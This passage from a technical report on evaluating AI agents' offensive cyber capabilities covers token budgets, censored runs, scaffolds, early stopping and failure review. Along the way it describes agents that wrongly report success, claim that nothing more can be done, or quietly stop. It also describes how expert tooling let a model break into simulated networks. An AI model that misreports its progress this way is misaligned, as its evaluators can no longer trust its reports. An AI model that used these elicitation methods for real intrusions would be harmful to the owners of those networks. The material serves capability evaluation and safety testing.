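AISI also estimated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon on its CTFs, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who used the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

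### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

For each of 78 CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a human would need. The minimum token count N grew as a power of the human time t, N = a·t^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens.

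The exponent may be somewhat higher than this. AISI capped the tokens in its runs, so the data exclude any task that needs more tokens than the cap allows, and those tasks are probably the long ones. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that problems that take humans ten times as long require about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. That study counted only reasoning tokens, whereas an agent also uses tokens for commands and their output.

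All of these exponents have the same consequence for capped tests. Suppose a one-hour task takes at least 2 million tokens and the exponent is 0.85. These values are illustrative, though AISI puts the number of tokens for an hour-long task in the millions.

| Human time | Minimum tokens | With a cap of 2.5 million | With a cap of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4 million | 6 times the minimum | 115 times the minimum |
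| 1 hour | 2 million | 1.25 times the minimum | 25 times the minimum |
| 4 hours | 6.5 million | Impossible | 8 times the minimum |
| 20 hours | 26 million | Impossible | 2 times the minimum |

Under the smaller cap, the agent has plenty of tokens to explore and correct mistakes on a ten-minute task, few to spare on a one-hour task, and too few to finish anything much longer. The cap alone would therefore make success fall with task length, but an evaluator who sees that pattern may conclude that the model cannot sustain long operations.

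The token cap cannot explain all the remaining failures on long tasks. Some must have other causes, which may lie in the model or elsewhere in the setup. If the minimum token count were the only limit, raising the cap twentyfold would make the longest possible task at least 20 times longer for any exponent up to 1, and about 13 times longer for the steeper exponent in *Think Fast*. AISI's measured horizon became only 7 times longer.

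### Larger tasks and larger spending

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons a model may use more compute. The task may be larger, in which case a human would also charge more for it. Or the model may use more compute on the same task, so that its cost rises as a share of what a human would charge. Extra spending improves performance only in the second case. Someone who argued that a success at 100 million tokens proves little, because a model can do almost anything if the evaluator spends enough, would be confusing the two.

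The large token budget for The Last Ones looks ordinary when measured per hour of human work. The task takes an expert 20 hours, so a budget of 100 million tokens allows 5 million per hour, the same rate as a 2.5-million cap on a half-hour CTF. A 2.5-million cap on The Last Ones would allow only 125,000 tokens per hour, so an evaluator who keeps one cap for all tasks restricts the longest ones much more severely. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for an attempt at The Last Ones, which is about 4% of the $2,000 an expert would cost if they charged $100 an hour.

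Redwood Research expects a given model's costs to grow in line with human costs up to some task length, after which each further gain takes disproportionately more compute. This is a hypothesis, which it illustrates with invented data. If the hypothesis is right, an evaluator should first scale the budget with the length of the task, so that long and short tasks are tested on equal terms. Spending beyond that would instead test what a richer attacker could get from the same model.

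### A capped run is censored data

A run that uses up its tokens without success shows that the agent did not succeed within the budget, but not whether it would have succeeded with more tokens. Similarly, a medical trial often ends while some patients are still alive. Statisticians call these patients' survival times censored, because they know only that the patients survived at least until the end of the trial.

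Counting runs that hit their token cap as failures can badly distort an estimate. Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts with a cap of 10 million tokens and five with a cap of 100 million. None of the first five succeeds, but two of the others do, after 40 and 70 million tokens. Counting every unfinished run as a failure gives a success rate of two in ten, or 20%. But the five short attempts all ended long before the earliest success, so they provide no evidence about what happens between 10 and 100 million tokens. The right estimate for a budget of 100 million is two in five, or 40%. To account for this, AISI fits its time horizons with a method that treats capped runs as censored.

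To apply this correction, the evaluator has to know how each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues found that, in the attempts with feedback, 13.2% of all TerminalBench runs ran out of tokens, which is 39% of the runs that failed. Running out of tokens accounted for 14% of failures on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other failed runs ended when the software stopped an agent that kept submitting the same answer. More tokens could not have rescued those runs unless the agent had also changed its approach. A larger budget would therefore be a sensible response to the TerminalBench failures but not to the SWE-Bench Pro failures.

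Readers of published results can seldom make this distinction. The researchers checked 61 system cards, leaderboards and papers on the same benchmarks, and 69% did not state a token limit.

A censored run, meaning one stopped by its token cap, is also not evidence that the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. An agent that has repeated a useless command for 20 million tokens will probably keep repeating it. If every attempt ended at the same cap, the data don't show how the agent would perform with a larger budget, so the evaluator can only extrapolate from the shape of the performance curve or run the task for longer.

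### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed total number of tokens can use them all on one long attempt (serial use) or divide them among several independent attempts (parallel use). McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth each, counting the set of ten as a success if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Type | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten overtake one |
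|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Stateful | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Stateful | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | Stateful | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stateless | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | Stateless | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

On stateless questions, splitting the token budget into ten fresh attempts worked much better than making one long attempt. On stateful tasks it worked only slightly better, and only when the total budget was near its maximum, because each short attempt has to redo the early work. Newer models benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

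The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A small, older model graded the answers, and in a check against two stronger graders, it scored 17% of a sample at least 0.2 points too high and 18% at least 0.2 points too low, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The researchers argue that these errors cancel, which is true for an average, but the best of ten scores is more likely to be one that the grader overrated.

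In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find the best split of tokens across attempts. They gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where each solution gets a numerical score and an agent can keep improving its solution. They converted the scores into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

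Independent attempts provide a natural baseline on this scale. If one side makes n attempts, the other makes m, and all attempts are equally good on average, then each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side made the best one are n to m. Ten times as many attempts give odds of ten to one, so independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. An agent whose rating rises faster than this is benefiting from its earlier work in the session. Once its rating rises more slowly, it is better to use the next tokens on a fresh start.

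Several of the four agents beat the yardstick at first, but when the researchers pooled the problems, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below it at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens into three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points (odds of almost five to one) and beat ten short sessions by 355 points (almost eight to one). Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then finds it increasingly hard to abandon. The crossing point differed between tasks, so an evaluator cannot apply the 38 million figure to other problems.

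These problems reward any improvement, whereas an end-to-end run succeeds only if the agent reaches the final objective, so the minimum length of an attempt matters more. No model has finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator split 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million each, all ten would almost certainly fail. Three attempts would get about 33 million each, only just above that minimum. The evaluator should first make each attempt long enough to finish with room for mistakes, then use any remaining tokens for more attempts. Long attempts can also get stuck in a bad approach, so a single very long run is weak evidence too.

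### Feedback that an attacker may not have

In half of the main experiment and in all the reused cyber data, the software gave the agent feedback on whether it had succeeded. A real attacker may not get this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, for example by running a program, and least realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

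Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it was not. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. However, it seemed to help agents decide when to change course on TerminalBench. They achieved 90% of the gain from resubmission within 5 answers with feedback, compared with 14 without it.

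Even the results without feedback may overstate the models' abilities, because an attempt counted as a success if any submitted answer was right. A user who cannot check answers would have to choose one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. A small pilot suggested that a language model could choose well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. Parallel attempts raise the same problem, since ten attempts help only a user who can recognise a successful one.

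This matters less for a cyber operation than for a written answer, because an intruder can usually see whether a login worked. It matters more for work whose result takes weeks to check. Feedback makes a success less representative of what an attacker could do alone, but it strengthens a negative result, because a model that fails with this help would be unlikely to do better without it.

### Evidence that more tokens do not always help

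All six models reached a plateau on HealthBench within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and their scores barely moved over the next several million tokens. AISI attributes this to the models having nothing to check their answers against. An agent that can run its code learns from errors, while a model answering a medical question has little beyond what it already knows. A harmful operation could include steps of either kind.

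METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, showed no clear plateau at the original token budget, yet its preliminary time horizon barely changed when the budget was quadrupled to 32 million tokens. A curve that is still rising at the cap therefore doesn't always mean that a larger budget would raise the result much. METR notes that an agent running out of tokens might "panic" and submit many solutions just before the end, which would bend the curve upwards wherever the cap was set. This test covered only one model on one set of tasks, and the original budget may already have been enough for most tasks within the model's reach, as the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro also suggest. Extra tokens do help software agents at lower budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 and 10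 million tokens.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence on cyber tasks. It tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and recorded how far each model got up a ladder of 16 capabilities. Every model had three attempts per bug, each limited to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. In the main setup, Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 bugs, while the other eight models, all publicly available, did not reach it on any.

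Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models failed because they lacked the necessary reasoning, not because of the 300-turn limit. Agents got stuck at the critical stage with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the limit had caused the failures, most failed attempts at that stage would have used all 300 turns. Mythos Preview's results also show that 300 turns can be enough.

The first of these observations is good evidence that a higher turn limit alone would have changed little. The second is less convincing, because a weaker model may also be able to succeed but need more turns than a stronger one. The models also used different amounts of compute for the same number of turns. The average attempt cost $204 for Mythos Preview, $51 for GPT-5.5 and less than $1 for the cheapest models, though prices per token account for part of that gap. Lee and Brumley report that each further stage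 took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, and interpret this as a sign of a reasoning limit. Such fast growth would also make a limit of 300 turns more restrictive. But their figures for Mythos Preview's successes show slower growth, from about 60 turns for the intermediate stages to between 110 and 200 for the whole chain.

A run that ends before the turn limit also does not prove a lack of ability. Some models stopped early on their own, and the main setup could not manage a long transcript. With OpenAI's own agent software instead of the standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 reached the top on one bug in 165 turns. The budget probably did not hold back most of the public models, so the cause may be the scaffold or the models themselves.

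### Two rules for choosing a budget

Irregular has proposed cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible. The figure is high at very small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and suggest that an evaluator can set the budget where cost per success is lowest to get a good estimate of capability without overspending.

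An invented example shows how the rule can go wrong. Four of ten attempts at a task succeed, after 4, 6, 40 and 45 million tokens, and the other six never do.

| Cap per attempt | Successes in ten | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | 49 million |
| 10 million | 2 | 45 million |
| 30 million | 2 | 125 million |
| 50 million | 4 | 99 million |

The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, where the evaluator would measure a success rate of 20%, half of the true rate at 50 million. That budget suits an attacker who wants many successes and cares about cost, but one who needs only a single success against an important target may be willing to pay double. Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success also fails when there are no successes at any budget, which is when a negative result needs support, because the cost per success is then infinite everywhere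 and has no minimum.

AISI is still working to define the minimum informative budget, which is based on the model's ability instead of on cost. The evaluator raises the budget until the model stops getting further, and treats results from smaller budgets as uninformative. This suits a negative result better than a cost-based budget does, because it directly tests whether more compute would reveal more ability.

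An evaluator who raises the token budget until the success rate levels off can still stop too soon. In the example above, the success rate stays at 20% between 10 and 30 million tokens before it doubles. On The Last Ones, no run finishes on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who tried 5, 10 and 20 million would see no growth and might take this for a plateau. The number of completed steps can show earlier that a larger budget helps, because it can keep rising while no run reaches the end.

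The definition of reach can also miss a capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if a model succeeds in at least two of five attempts. A model that completes a simulation in 30% of runs, as Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones, would pass that test less than half the time. Requiring two successes makes sense for ranking models because it excludes lucky results, but one genuine success is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do something. For one long simulation, the evaluator should make more than five attempts and look for any success.

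A budget that was sufficient for last year's models may also be too small for this year's, so the evaluator has to repeat the check for each new model. Sometimes the success rate may still be rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each further doubling added the same amount, a success rate of 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Budgets on that scale are now realistic. AISI cites a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, and made progress that earlier models could not. AISI is developing ways to forecast such results from cheaper runs. Until those forecasts have proved accurate, an evaluator who sees success still rising at the largest affordable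 budget has found only a lower bound on the model's ability, and should report the budget together with the failure.

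## Experiments on scaffolds, tools and early stopping

A larger token budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. On ExploitBench, for example, GPT-5.5 reached the top of the ladder only with OpenAI's own agent software. Researchers measure how much the scaffold matters by keeping the model fixed and varying the software around it.

### What a scaffold decides

| Part of the scaffold | What it decides | How it can end a run that the model could have finished |
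|---|---|---|
| Memory | What stays in the transcript and what a summary replaces | The agent loses a password it found earlier, or the transcript overflows the context window |
| Tool interface | Which tools the agent has, how it must phrase commands and how much output it sees | The scaffold cannot read a sensible command, or one command floods the transcript with useless output |
| Planning | Whether the agent must write a plan, and whether anything checks its progress | The agent spends the whole run on a side path |
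| Error handling | What happens after a crash, a timeout or a malformed reply | One error stops the run instead of returning a message that the agent could act on |
| Stopping | Who may declare the run over, and when | The agent gives up or wrongly reports success, and the scaffold accepts this |

Short tasks rarely expose these faults, and one fault can hide another. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an openly released coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 200 CTF challenges and recorded how its failed attempts ended. When they raised the limit on each attempt from 10 turns to 30, the average number of attempts that ran out of turns fell from 131 to 73. But attempts that ended because the scaffold could not read the agent's output rose from 14 to 61, and attempts that overflowed the context window rose from 13 to 32.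 The agent still failed 193 of the 200 challenges, compared with 195 before.

Most of these challenges were probably too hard for the model in any scaffold, so fixing the output format might have changed little. The recorded reason a run ended is only the first limit the agent hit, so an evaluator who removes that limit has to check what stops the agent next.

### Early evidence from GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much different kinds of improvements help the same underlying model. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

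In a basic scaffold with only a command line and Python, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI trained further and released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then improved the scaffold in stages. It adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The final scaffold solved 38%, but the gain over the basic scaffold was not statistically significant.

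METR tentatively concluded that dramatic further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators, but the result is old, and each score had a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so the true gain could be larger than the one METR measured.

The same experiment also showed how easily a scaffold can lower a score. Two ready-made scaffolds, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct (a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting), did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The ReAct version did worse even though METR had added code to shorten long outputs and stop slow commands. Without that code, it performed very poorly.

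### A controlled comparison with newer models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models, with hypotheses registered in advance. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require searching the web, reading files and calculating. Each model attempted each of 139 questions three times in each scaffold.

One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In another, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that judged whether the answer was good enough. In the last, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the share of completed attempts that were correct on the harder of the two levels.

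| Model | ReAct loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 53% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

An evaluator who used only the ReAct loop would have ranked Opus 4.7 far below GPT-5.5. With the three-role scaffold, Opus came out ahead.

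The ReAct loop also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the scores in its column reflect both the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, but which one worked better still depended on the model. Switching from the three-role scaffold to the plan-first one cut Haiku's score by more than half but raised Gemini's by 11 points. A scaffold that works well with one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

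Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder level the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. Harmful end-to-end operations are hard tasks for most models, so evaluators cannot assume that better models will make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

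A technical fault ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds, when Anthropic's servers began to return an error code that its published client software could not read. Counting these attempts as wrong answers shrinks the gap for Opus on the harder level from 28 points to 14. On the easier level, it makes the ReAct loop look 13 points better than the plan-first scaffold for Opus, although the two were almost equal in the unaffected attempts. Leaving out the affected attempts is fairer, though it could overstate the structured scaffolds' performance if the fault occurred mostly on harder questions.

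Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about long runs. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, so a separate planning step may have added reasoning that current agents already do by default. The attempts were also short, averaging 6 to 22 tool calls on the harder level, depending on the scaffold. When a tool error occurred on that level, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the ReAct loop and 57% and 51% of the time in the structured scaffolds. Agents have many more errors to recover from in an end-to-end run, so such a difference could matter more there.

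### When small changes make no difference

Some details of a scaffold matter less. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes cyber tests that teams from the UK, Australia and the EU ran on two open models, in which changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect on the overall success rate. The tests had limited statistical power and could have missed a modest effect, but they give no reason to spend weeks refining one prompt.

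In the same tests, the models ran into bugs in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, and the exercise's organisers thought more capable models would probably have found those routes. For these models, fixing the bugs was a more promising way to raise scores than rewording the instructions.

### Agents that stop by themselves

A run can also end because the agent stops on its own with plenty of budget left. UK AISI reports that one of the two models in the joint exercise gave up much sooner than the other. Some early stops are soft refusals, in which a model avoids a harmful task without openly declining it. Agents also stop early on harmless tasks, so unwillingness to do harm cannot explain every early stop.

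In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the original time limits, and added an instruction to work for the whole of a stated period. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different period each time. The longest period was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
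|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 12.1 times |

On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested period. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a subset of the tasks, most of the difference in early stopping depended on the model rather than the scaffold. Changing the scaffold therefore doesn't necessarily prevent early stopping.

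The agents were also poor at predicting how long a task would take them. They mostly overestimated, and their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. After finishing, they could estimate the elapsed time well from timestamps in the transcript. Without timestamps and other clues, the typical error grew to a factor of about 2.6 for Fable and Astra and 5.4 for Sol. Context compaction might have a similar effect if the summary leaves out the times. An agent in a long run may then decide that it is running out of time when it has hours left.

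However, a long run does not prove that the agent kept making progress. The researchers could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of these the agent appeared to finish and then waited, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. Asking for more time also often left the score unchanged. Each agent scored the same at the shortest and longest requested times on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher at the longest on only about a quarter. There were large gains, though. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each agent attempted each task only once per requested time, so chance explains some of the changes in both directions.

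An end-to-end run has a definite objective, so an agent has less reason to mistake a partial result for a finished one than in open-ended work. But it can still wrongly conclude that the objective can't be reached.

Experiments published in June 2026 tested how to keep agents working productively. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that made a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would score highly, and it could request a limited number of the judge's scores. As this allowance grew, the agent requested more scores but used a smaller share of the allowance. Two changes together roughly doubled its results at every allowance. The researchers told the agent that a near-perfect result was achievable and gave it general advice on how to search. They also added handoffs, in which the scaffold ended the session whenever the agent submitted its work and started a fresh agent with the same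 files and a summary.

The agent didn't request more scores with the new prompt, but it made better use of each one. The handoffs kept it working longer. Cruder ways of pushing agents to continue worked badly. When the scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually insisted that they had tried everything useful, although these runs had used less than half of their allowance on average. When the scaffold required agents to use 95% of the allowance before finishing, they used up the rest on large, repetitive batches.

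This was one kind of harmless task, and nobody has shown that the same methods would double success on a simulated attack. But the result casts doubt on an agent's statement that nothing more can be done. When an agent says this in a failed end-to-end run, an evaluator can restart it with its notes and tell it that the simulation has a solution. This doesn't give the agent an unrealistic advantage, because an attacker can tell an agent the same about a real target without knowing whether it is true.

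### Higher-level tools on simulated networks

The largest reported effect in a harmful domain comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each, with known weaknesses and no defenders. The model was tested in two setups. In the first, it typed ordinary commands, guided by a prompt the researchers wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. In the second, it chose among five kinds of high-level action, and separate software worked out the details and carried out the action. The second setup also kept a searchable record of the network and suggested possible routes through it.

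Each setup had five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the agent reached at least one critical asset, such as a protected database, in any of the five attempts. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks with ordinary commands and on 37 with the higher-level tools, including 28 where it succeeded on all five attempts. The standard was lenient, though. Even with the tools, Sonnet 4 obtained every critical asset in only 9 networks.

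An evaluator who tested with only ordinary commands would have reported five failures in five attempts on each of 37 networks. More attempts would have done little to correct this, because every attempt used the same weak interface.

### Does the scaffold do the work itself?

One objection to Singer and colleagues' result is that if expert programmers write software that carries out each stage of an operation, a success may reflect the programmers' ability rather than the model's.

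Much of the evidence supports this objection. The software contained ready-made methods for exploiting known weaknesses, and the same team built both the software and the test networks. The choice of model also made little difference. With the software, ten models, including small and old ones, each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks, while the large models had succeeded on only two of those ten with ordinary commands. If a weak model does nearly as well as a strong one, the software is probably supplying what the weak model lacks.

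Singer and colleagues also replaced the ready-made software for each kind of action with a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had to work out the details itself in at most ten exchanges. Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks in this test when it handled all five kinds of action. When it handled only one kind and the ready-made software did the rest, it could succeed on all three, depending on the kind. The model therefore had some of the required skills but could not carry out the whole operation, at least within ten exchanges per action.

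Another variation removed the five high-level actions and left the models with 19 smaller ready-made ones, the record of the network and the suggested routes. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. The small actions matched the ones that the expert software used inside the high-level actions, but the models didn't know how to combine them, which the software had previously done for them.

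Caldera, an established expert tool with a library of over 1,000 actions but no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks that Singer and colleagues used for this comparison. This suggests that a planner that can respond to what it finds is valuable, but Caldera differs from their software in too many other ways for the comparison to measure the language model's contribution. A better test would keep their tools and replace the language model with a simple fixed procedure for choosing the next action.

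So the 37 successes measure Sonnet 4 combined with expert software. They don't show that Sonnet 4 had the whole ability and that a clumsy interface had hidden it. This distinction hardly matters for a threat model in which the attacker can use public tools, because Singer and colleagues released their code and anyone with access to the model could try the same combination.

An evaluator who wants to know what the model itself contributes can ask four questions about each part of a scaffold.

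| Question | If the part helps with the interface | If the part supplies expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone who knows nothing about the harmful domain have written it? | Yes | No |
| Does it help on harmless tasks of similar length? | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Does a much weaker model succeed with it? | Rarely | Nearly as often as a strong one |
| Does a version that the model writes for itself work as well? | Usually | Only if the model already has the expertise |

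By these tests, shortening long outputs, returning clear error messages and keeping searchable notes count as help with the interface. An evaluator should include them in any serious test, because a competent user would add them. A library of ready-made attack methods supplies expertise, and the evaluator should report results with and without it. Some scaffolds combine interface help with expertise. When Singer and colleagues removed the models' access to both the searchable record of the network and the suggested routes, success fell by one to five networks out of ten. The record is mostly memory and the suggested routes are partly advice, but removing them together doesn't show how much each contributed.

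### What a small compute budget added

Wei and colleagues avoided the problem of supplied expertise by allowing no outside help. The agent could improve only by learning from its own attempts and from being told whether it had found the flag. They started with 100 CTFs from a competition for high-school students and discarded ten that were unsolvable for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a missing file or a server that no longer existed. They used 54 of the rest for development and kept the other 36 for the final test. They also removed the tool that let the agent give up.

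The agent initially solved 58% of the test tasks per attempt. Wei and colleagues raised this to over 81% with 8 hours of computing time on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36.

| Setup | Average number of the 36 test tasks failed |
|---|---|
| One attempt with the original setup | 15.1 to 16.2 |
| One attempt after the model redesigned its scaffold | 13.2 to 13.4 |
| One attempt after training on its own successes | 16.6 to 16.8 |
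| Ten attempts with the same prompt | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, with the model revising the prompt after each failure | 6.7 |

Most of the improvement came from repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues consider revising the prompt more efficient, but its advantage after ten attempts was only 0.3 tasks. The redesigned scaffold solved about three more tasks on a single attempt, mainly because its replies no longer broke the required format.

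The evidence on self-training is mixed and doesn't establish that this kind of training helps. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful transcripts from the development tasks, which is much lighter training than someone with the weights could do. They report that five passes through this data raised the chance of success for every number of attempts they tried, but their failure counts show no reduction in failed tasks. After ten passes, the agent got stuck repeating itself about twice as often, and it did worse over many attempts because its answers had become less varied.

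These gains depend on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues found much larger gains where the agent could reset the target. Someone analysing a copied file can try as often as they like, but a live network may lock an account or raise an alarm after a failed attempt. An attacker with only one chance at the real target may still be able to build a copy and rehearse on it. Evaluators should therefore state whether the threat model allows resets, and should not apply the gain from repeated attempts to an attacker who has only one attempt.

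### Picking the best of many configurations

Trying many scaffolds creates the opposite risk, that an evaluator will overestimate the model. Suppose the model's true success rate is 30% with each of 20 scaffolds, and the evaluator tests each scaffold in ten runs. There is a 62% chance that at least one scaffold will succeed in six or more runs, in which case reporting only the best result would make the success rate look at least twice as high as it is.

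*The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, corrected for two opposite errors in measuring what a user could achieve. Running a single model once underestimates it, because a user can combine models and repeat attempts, while taking the highest of several noisy scores overestimates it. Even after both corrections, the study found that the usual method greatly underestimated performance. At the same cost as the best single model, the best combination of models and repeated runs made 82% fewer errors. That figure is for a collection of models on mostly short tasks, so it doesn't estimate how much a better scaffold would improve one model's performance in an end-to-end run.

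The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure success on another, because luck that helped a scaffold win on the first set will not carry over to the second. Wei and colleagues did this when the model redesigned its own scaffold. They selected versions on the 54 development tasks, then found on the test tasks that further redesign had stopped helping. The agent failed 13.2 test tasks after two rounds of redesign and 13.4 after nine. Their headline gain of over 40% may be slightly too high, because they used results on the test tasks themselves to pick the best setting within the compute budget.

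An evaluator may have only one or two long simulations, too few to divide into two large sets. Fresh runs of the chosen scaffold on the same simulation remove the effect of lucky runs, but they don't reveal whether the scaffold has become tailored to that simulation, for example because its designers kept adding instructions until the agent passed a particular obstacle. Detecting this requires a second simulation with a different layout, or a harmless long task that uses the same tools.

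Selection bias matters less for a negative result than for a reported success rate. Picking the best of 20 scaffolds can only raise the measured score, so if even the best one never completes the operation, the selection has made the test stricter. The evaluator needs a separate test set to estimate how often the model succeeds, but not to search for a first success. A first success counts no matter how many scaffolds were tried before it, as long as nobody built the solution into the scaffold. For that search, Starace advises running at least one alternative scaffold, and the GAIA results suggest choosing one with a different structure instead of a reworded prompt.

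## What transcript review finds about why agents fail

Trying another scaffold can show that a model is more capable than its first score indicated, but it is an inefficient way to look for faults if the evaluator doesn't know what went wrong. The transcript of a run records what the agent saw, wrote and did. An evaluator who reads it can often tell whether the model reasoned badly, a tool crashed or the agent refused to start, and can then decide what to fix.

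### METR's three kinds of failure

In 2024 METR published guidelines that sort an agent's failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. The guidelines apply after the evaluator has trained the model to work as an agent and given it the best scaffold available. A failure is spurious if an easy fix would remove it and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix. A failure is a tradeoff if it has an easy fix for the task at hand that might make the agent worse at other tasks.

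| | Spurious failure | Tradeoff | Real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The model refuses on ethical grounds; a tool doesn't work; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its summaries leave out something important | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, forgets its goal or struggles to use information from earlier in the run |
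| On development tasks | Fix every one | Fix the most important ones, or decide to treat them as spurious | Try in good faith to fix them |
| On test tasks | Fix the fault and rerun, repair the run and continue it, or count it as a success | Leave as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious | Leave as a failure |

METR always counts failures caused by bugs as spurious, whether the bug is in the agent, the task or the infrastructure. It counts failures caused by missing knowledge as spurious if adding one piece of text to every prompt would supply that knowledge (today's date, for example). The test is stricter for bad habits such as giving up. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject must be able to spot and correct the mistake, and GPT-4 must be able to learn to recognise it. The mistake must also recur and mostly go in the same direction, as when an agent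 always assumes tasks are easier than they are.

The evaluator works on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has been dealt with. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough. The evaluator then runs the separate test tasks.

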